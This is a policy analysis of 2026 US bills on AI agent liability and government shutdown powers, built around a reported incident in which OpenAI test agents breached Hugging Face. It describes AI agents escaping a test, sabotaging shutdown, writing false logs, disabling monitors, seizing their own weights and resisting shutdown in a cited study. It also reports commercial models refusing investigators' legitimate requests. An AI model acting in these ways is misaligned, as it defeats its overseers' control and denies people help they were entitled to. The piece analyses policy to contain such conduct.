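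The criminal penalties are the bill's most unusual feature. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of large AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". The threat of prison partly solves the problem of the judgment-proof developer, because an executive can't avoid prison by letting the company go bankrupt. It would also give executives a reason to act on a small breach, as would the punitive damages that Gabriel Weil proposes for smaller accidents. But American criminal law usually requires more than carelessness for a prison sentence. A "reason to know" standard could punish an executive who sincerely but wrongly believed that the safeguards were adequate, and defence lawyers would attack it.

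### Trahan's CLAIM Act and other proposals

Representative Lori Trahan, who had worked on the FRONTIER Act's disclosure and audit rules, published a separate liability draft on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that her CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) described a draft meant to help injured people recover damages. Hugging Face was one such third party, with no say over how OpenAI ran its tests.

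This announced aim does not show what standard of fault the draft CLAIM Act would apply, so it is too early to call the Act a strict liability bill. Congress could make suits easier by imposing strict liability, but it could also keep negligence and give victims access to a developer's records or let them recover purely financial losses.

| Law or proposal | Who could be liable | Standard of fault |
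|---|---|---|
| **Computer Fraud and Abuse Act** | Whoever accesses the computer | Intentional access without authorisation |
| **AI Agent Accountability Act, operators** | Companies or people running an agent | Knowing operation and reckless damage |
| **AI Agent Accountability Act, developers** | Companies that build an agent | Knew or had reason to know that it could hack, and failed to use reasonable safeguards |
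| **CLAIM Act draft** | Developers | Unclear |

Other legislators wanted safety rules instead. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed security standards for AI agents. Another bill that cited the breach was drafted before it happened. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced his AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role, and mentioned the breach when he presented the bill. But he had released a draft on 29 June, more than a week before the attack (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

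### Objections and prospects

RedState's opinion article *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compared the Hawley-Murphy bill to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison works when a criminal uses an agent to hack somebody, and the article is right that the criminal then deserves most of the blame. But it fits the Hugging Face breach badly, because no criminal was using the agents. OpenAI had built them and was running them itself.

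The same article warned that heavy penalties would slow American companies in a race with China. Two Republican senators at the hearing, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, also stressed competition with China, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation for similar reasons. Penalties could make a developer slower to release an agent, but the delay depends on what courts consider reasonable, and a company that already monitors its agents well would have less to change.

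Ramakrishnan's worry about excessive refusals applies here too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. If courts treated frequent refusals as proof of reasonable care, the next victim might have even more trouble finding help, so a sensible standard would have to account for defenders' needs.

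Smaller businesses have a different complaint. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Under such terms, the travel agency in the example could be sued for running the agent and recover nothing from the company that designed it. The ARCH Act would void contracts that shift a developer's liability in this way.

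Hawley's product analogy fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because American product liability generally applies to things that a company sells or distributes, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype. He told the hearing, "At the end of the day, they're a product", and gave the example of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. A bill that applies to developers and operators can cover an internal prototype if liability does not depend on a sale.

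The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. By mid-October, Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. RedState thought the Hawley-Murphy bill was unlikely to pass in the current Congress. Neither that bill nor the CLAIM Act appears to have become law by December. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

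## The AI Kill Switch Act and other shutdown powers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the means to switch their systems off, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to do so. SB 1047 would have required a similar capability in California but left the decision to use it mainly to the developer. When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June, it had to rely on export law because Congress had never passed a law for shutting down AI systems.

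### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such technology to others through an online service or similar means and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

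If "such technology" in the revenue test means one particular model, a model released in June has no revenue from the previous year, so the company would have no duties for its newest and probably most capable product until January at the earliest. Reading the phrase as all of a company's expensive models together avoids this problem. The sponsors probably intended that reading, but the wording allows either.

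The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, could settle which companies and systems the bill covers, because it would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. This is a broader power than California's agency would have had under SB 1047, which fixed the minimum training cost in the statute.

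### What the switch must do

CISA would require each company to be able to stop its model from producing answers, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. SB 1047 also covered models still in training. H.R. 9917 does not mention training, so a company might comply without being able to stop a training run quickly.

The ability to shut a system down completely would be compulsory, but the agency would only have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. If a model started probing other companies' networks, for example, turning off its internet access might be enough, and a hospital could keep using it to summarise patients' notes.

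CISA would have 90 days to issue its rules but 180 days to issue voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. Companies might have to install a switch three months before the government published any advice on how it should work. The bill does not expressly require companies to test their switches, and CISA would check that a shutdown had worked only after ordering one, so a fault might not be discovered until the switch was needed.

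### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Only one of the four kinds of covered incident requires someone to have been hurt.

| Trigger | Injury or loss required | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| **Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction** | None | An agent deletes the program that would stop it |
| **Unintended conduct that causes serious harm** | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | An agent running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and kills 12 workers |
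| **Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism** | None | An agent writes false entries in its activity log |
| **Loss of control** | None | An agent gains access to its own weights without permission |

The threshold of 10 deaths is a tenth of the ARCH Act's, and the deaths need not occur in a single event or within a set period. The Secretary could therefore try to reach it by counting 10 suicides linked to the same chatbot. That would require deciding that the chatbot caused them, a question no jury appears to have decided for even one death.

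Under the other three triggers, a precursor incident is enough reason to act. This is sensible, because a shutdown is most useful before the harm occurs. It also means the bill's power depends heavily on words such as "concealment" and "goal", which even engineers use loosely.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California's SB 53 has the same deadline, but New York's law and the federal FRONTIER Act allow 72 hours. Fifteen days is slow for an emergency power, because a system that has gained access to its own weights could copy them to another company's servers in much less time.

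### One order, from incident to appeal

Suppose a developer that meets both tests sells an AI agent to 2,000 customers, including an electricity company that uses it to plan repairs. On 1 March the developer learns that the electricity company's agent has switched off the software that monitors it. Nobody is hurt and the power stays on. This is still a covered incident because the agent has subverted a monitoring mechanism, so the developer must report it by 16 March. It does so on 2 March.

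The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement. At noon on 3 March she orders the developer to stop the agent from changing settings on any customer's systems. She also has the power to order a full shutdown, but any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

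The developer must, as soon as practicable, save the model's weights and records of the agent's actions, tell customers how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks that the developer has complied, inspecting its premises if necessary. The Secretary must also report to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline.

The developer believes that the electricity company installed the agent incorrectly. It has until noon on 5 March to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while she decides. If it asks at the deadline, she has until 10 March to reply, and if she doesn't, the request counts as refused. The developer also has until 2 May to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill does not specify whether the court may suspend the order during the case, but federal appeals courts generally can.

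The order has no end date. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to lift the restriction, even if the developer fixes the fault within a week, or to give the company written reasons. Commerce's letter to Anthropic had the same two flaws. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire within 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary renewed them.

If the developer defied the order, it could be fined up to $20 million a day after a hearing. Other violations would carry fines of up to $2 million a day, except minor ones that the company corrects within 30 days. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, 25 days of the maximum fine would equal a year's revenue. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to keep running and pay the fine. In that case, the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene, and executives who ignored a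 judge would face much more serious consequences.

### Why the bill might miss the breach

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites the Hugging Face breach and the June order against Anthropic, and claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both. But the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach. The breach may have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill, but it does not seem to have shaped the wording, which fits the breach poorly.

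The first difficulty is that a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. OpenAI's agents escaped while taking a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that everything they did was part of the test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of that environment. This is a reasonable argument about red-teaming, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

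The second difficulty is that the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The bill's text is slightly less clear, because this condition appears in the definition of a covered company, not of a covered system. OpenAI offers other expensive models to the public, and if those are enough to make it a covered company, its duties might extend to its prototypes too. If the condition applies to the particular model that caused the incident, they would not.

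CISA could resolve the second problem but not the first. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the agency would determine which incidents the bill covers. But the bill's text lets CISA update only the definitions of covered companies and systems, so the exclusion for testing would remain until Congress changed it.

Some exclusion for testing is reasonable. Researchers provoke models into lying and resisting shutdown to learn how to prevent it, and a company that had to report every such result to Homeland Security would probably run fewer tests. Congress could protect this work by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. The law would then cover an agent that reached another company's servers, even if it started in a test.

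Even with that change, a switch would not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI didn't notice it until six days after it ended. The reporting duty might have helped more. In late May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission, so a report would have been due in June, leaving time to ask questions before the attack.

The bill would have been little help in the Anthropic case either. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's filters, but nobody reported that the model had hidden anything, resisted a shutdown or caused a death. Their work also looks like structured testing. The bill leaves export law unchanged, so Commerce could send the same letter again.

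### Who else could order a shutdown

Congress has several other proposals to choose from, and they give the decision to different people at different times.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they could do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Secretary of Homeland Security | Order a company to restrict or shut down a system | After a covered incident |
| **Senate draft** | The federal government, details unsettled | Block a model's release | When officials judge the model unsafe |
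| **Sanders-Casar bill** | A new federal AI department | Refuse permission to develop advanced AI | Before development |
| **Anthropic's draft** | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Suspend a model | When it poses an imminent danger of mass harm |

Three senators are negotiating the Senate draft: Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, wrote that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run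 the safety tests.

A power to block releases could keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, which the AI Kill Switch Act cannot do. But it would not obviously help with a model that escapes during internal testing, because the company has not tried to release it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would intervene earliest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Sanders introduced it on 3 September, according to MeriTalk. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit system, government access to companies' data centres, and prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst offenders.

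In announcing the bill, Casar said that AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The comparison is fair about permits, since a food truck usually needs one before it opens and an AI model does not. Deciding what to ban is harder. According to Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. No company sells the second kind, but a strict official could plausibly argue that some existing models already meet the first description. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* adds that the ban extends to systems that can subvert shutdown commands. Under Lieu's bill, such a system's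 resistance to an instruction would be a covered incident, whereas Sanders and Casar would prohibit anyone from building the system.

In September, two years after vetoing SB 1047 and its shutdown duty, California Governor Newsom issued an executive order that calls for an expert panel to develop new safety measures. Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, reported that he wants such a switch for frontier models. The panel can recommend one, but requiring private companies to install it would probably take a statute. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the Legislature will decide whether to enact one.

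In Britain, an amendment in May 2026 dealt with shutting down data centres. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* described the live political question as who controls the most powerful models. Unlike a power over developers, a power over data centres could stop a downloaded model that no developer controls, if officials knew which building it was running in. However, shutting down a large data centre may also cut off thousands of unrelated customers, and somebody could restart the model in another country.

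The federal proposals would also fit together poorly. The FRONTIER Act would reserve emergency orders over catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary. If Congress passed it alongside the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that received an order from Homeland Security could readily argue in court that only the Commerce Secretary had the power to issue it.

### Copies that nobody can switch off

SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, because a developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. H.R. 9917 has no such limit. It requires a company to be able to "shut down such technology", so under a strict reading, a company that publishes its weights could not comply.

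The opposite reading is just as awkward. The bill applies to companies that offer a system through a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a download is arguably neither. A company that only published weights might then have no duties, while one that kept its model on its own servers, where a switch works, would have to build one. CISA could correct this when it updates the definitions, because it must then consider how companies make their weights available, but it could not create a switch for copies already on other people's computers.

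Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote in Reason that American law does not govern Chinese systems, and he fears that American developers will bear costs that their foreign rivals avoid. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, disagrees. He says in the sponsors' press release that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers. Customers may well pay more for an agent that its developer can stop, but that gives developers a commercial reason to build a switch even without a law. It is a weaker argument for letting the government use the switch.

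### Hospitals, banks and a switch worth stealing

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that the bill would add a point of failure to banking, power grids and water systems as they come to depend on AI agents. If the government shut down an agent that a hospital uses to order blood, patients could suffer even though the shutdown was meant to protect people.

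When CISA writes its rules, it must consider milder measures, such as letting companies move customers to a backup or an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. When the Secretary issues an emergency order, she must match it to the incident, but the bill does not require her to weigh the damage that the shutdown itself might do. The company also notifies its customers only after it receives the order. Congress could add a sentence requiring the Secretary to weigh that damage. The late notice is harder to fix, because an earlier warning might also give an attacker time to move, and hospitals would still need a way to work without the agent.

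The same article compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the following year. The article warns that attackers could exploit a mandatory kill switch in the same way, although it notes that the chip threatened people's privacy while a kill switch threatens their access to a service.

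A bigger weakness in the comparison is that Homeland Security would order the company to act and the company would use its own controls, so the government would have no switch of its own. Every company that runs a model on its own servers already has some way of turning it off, and Anthropic disabled two models within hours in June. Still, the bill would encourage companies to make shutdown faster and more complete, which would also make the controls more valuable to a hostile government or a bribed employee. The bill sets no security standard for these controls, but a company could reduce the danger by requiring several people to approve a full shutdown, which would make it somewhat slower.

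### Political misuse and unclear triggers

Thierer also warned in Reason that a government-mandated switch over a communications technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He sees a conflict with the First Amendment. According to the article, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because of fears about free speech. His concern is understandable after June, when officials restricted one company's models without publishing their evidence and the Defense Secretary celebrated.

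Lieu responds that the government needs "clear authority and process". His bill improves on the June order by listing the events that justify an order, requiring a report to Congress and naming a court that can review the decision. But the Secretary is a political appointee who can act without a judge's approval, and the company must obey while it appeals. Critics have also paid too little attention to a clause requiring companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms of service. She would still need a covered incident before ordering a suspension, but an administration that wanted to cut off a critic could look for one.

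Anthropic, the target of the June order, has proposed a stricter safeguard. Its draft bill, described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, would require Commerce to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. No other agency could halt a model on its own. The draft would also override some state laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* contrasts this with Anthropic's view in June that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker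 than the FRONTIER Act.

Requiring a judge's approval would make political abuse much harder. Judges can act within a day in an emergency, but they would need evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, and when an agent has just disabled its monitor, there is little evidence of what it will do next. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary order a shutdown at once, with the order expiring after a few days unless a judge extended it. None of the four proposals in the table seems to do this.

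Kevin Frazier, a critic of strict liability for AI, has also criticised shutdown proposals in a paper with Lisa Klaassen. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Lieu's bill is clear about who decides and reasonably clear about what a shutdown covers, apart from downloaded copies and prototypes.

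Their strongest criticism concerns when a shutdown would be justified. The bill defines loss of control as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Suppose a customer-service agent starts giving refunds that company policy forbids, because refunds earn it better ratings. It is pursuing an unintended goal, but this is not an emergency. It would be disproportionate for the Secretary to shut the agent down, but its developer might still have to report it, along with thousands of similar cases, or risk a fine. CISA would then have to search these reports for the dangerous incidents. Limiting the definition to the examples the bill gives, such as an agent that changes its own safety restrictions, would remove most of these reports.

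### Systems that resist

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that companies are already building emergency shutdown mechanisms, but that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. TechRound cites a Berkeley study in which seven frontier models worked to avoid being shut down. Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, imagines a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators, then attacks air traffic control. The article treats such scenarios as science fiction and a poor basis for policy.

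Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also thinks the discussion is premature. He told NBC News that AI systems cannot yet take over computers and make themselves impossible to shut down, and that he would rather require companies to monitor them (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The Hugging Face breach supports his preference for monitoring. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, but the models apparently kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could have stopped them if it had known what they were doing.

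A shutdown duty would still be useful, because a company that detects an attack has to be able to end it. But a law that required a switch but not good monitoring would leave out the part that failed in July. Thierer adds that companies might treat the government's requirements as "a sort of false baseline of safety" and stop there. That risk is real, but there is currently no federal baseline, and the bill would not prevent anyone from doing more.

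### Prospects in December 2026

In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. "This is a common sense idea," he told Bloomberg Government on 9 November. On 18 November House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, which he takes up in January.

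Until then, Republicans control both chambers, and Speaker Mike Johnson has shown little interest in acting quickly. He said in September that if Congress "just races in" to regulate AI, the United States would lose the race to China, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Senate also blocked a simpler shutdown bill that month, Louisiana Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. A vote on Lieu's bill before January therefore looks unlikely.

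The new Congress will be friendlier to such bills. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Some Republicans are interested. Moran co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen House members. The caucus plans to help write bills and to respond when AI systems malfunction.

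Trump is the larger obstacle. Giella recalls that Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. In September he called fears of an AI takeover "a hoax" but added that the country had to be "a little bit careful" (both quoted in CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

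None of these statements rejects shutdowns themselves, and his own Commerce Department had forced one in June. He may object less to a power his officials would control than to permits, audits or a pause. But a president who thinks he already has enough power has little reason to sign a bill that would also give companies a defined way to appeal.

Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and his preferred alternative is the White House Accord, which he signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that relies largely on internal and outside auditors, though it leaves room for later regulation. Because the accord is voluntary, a company decides how to respond if an auditor warns it about a dangerous model.

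David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told companies worried about their unreleased models that they could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if a product enabled a damaging cyberattack. This argument for relying on liability is weakest for the largest disasters, whose damages no company could pay, and for attacks by models a company never sold.

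Congress had not settled on a common approach by early December. The Associated Press reported that lawmakers still disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones. Lieu says he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government. San Francisco has elected Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, to the House. His federal agenda includes independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them.
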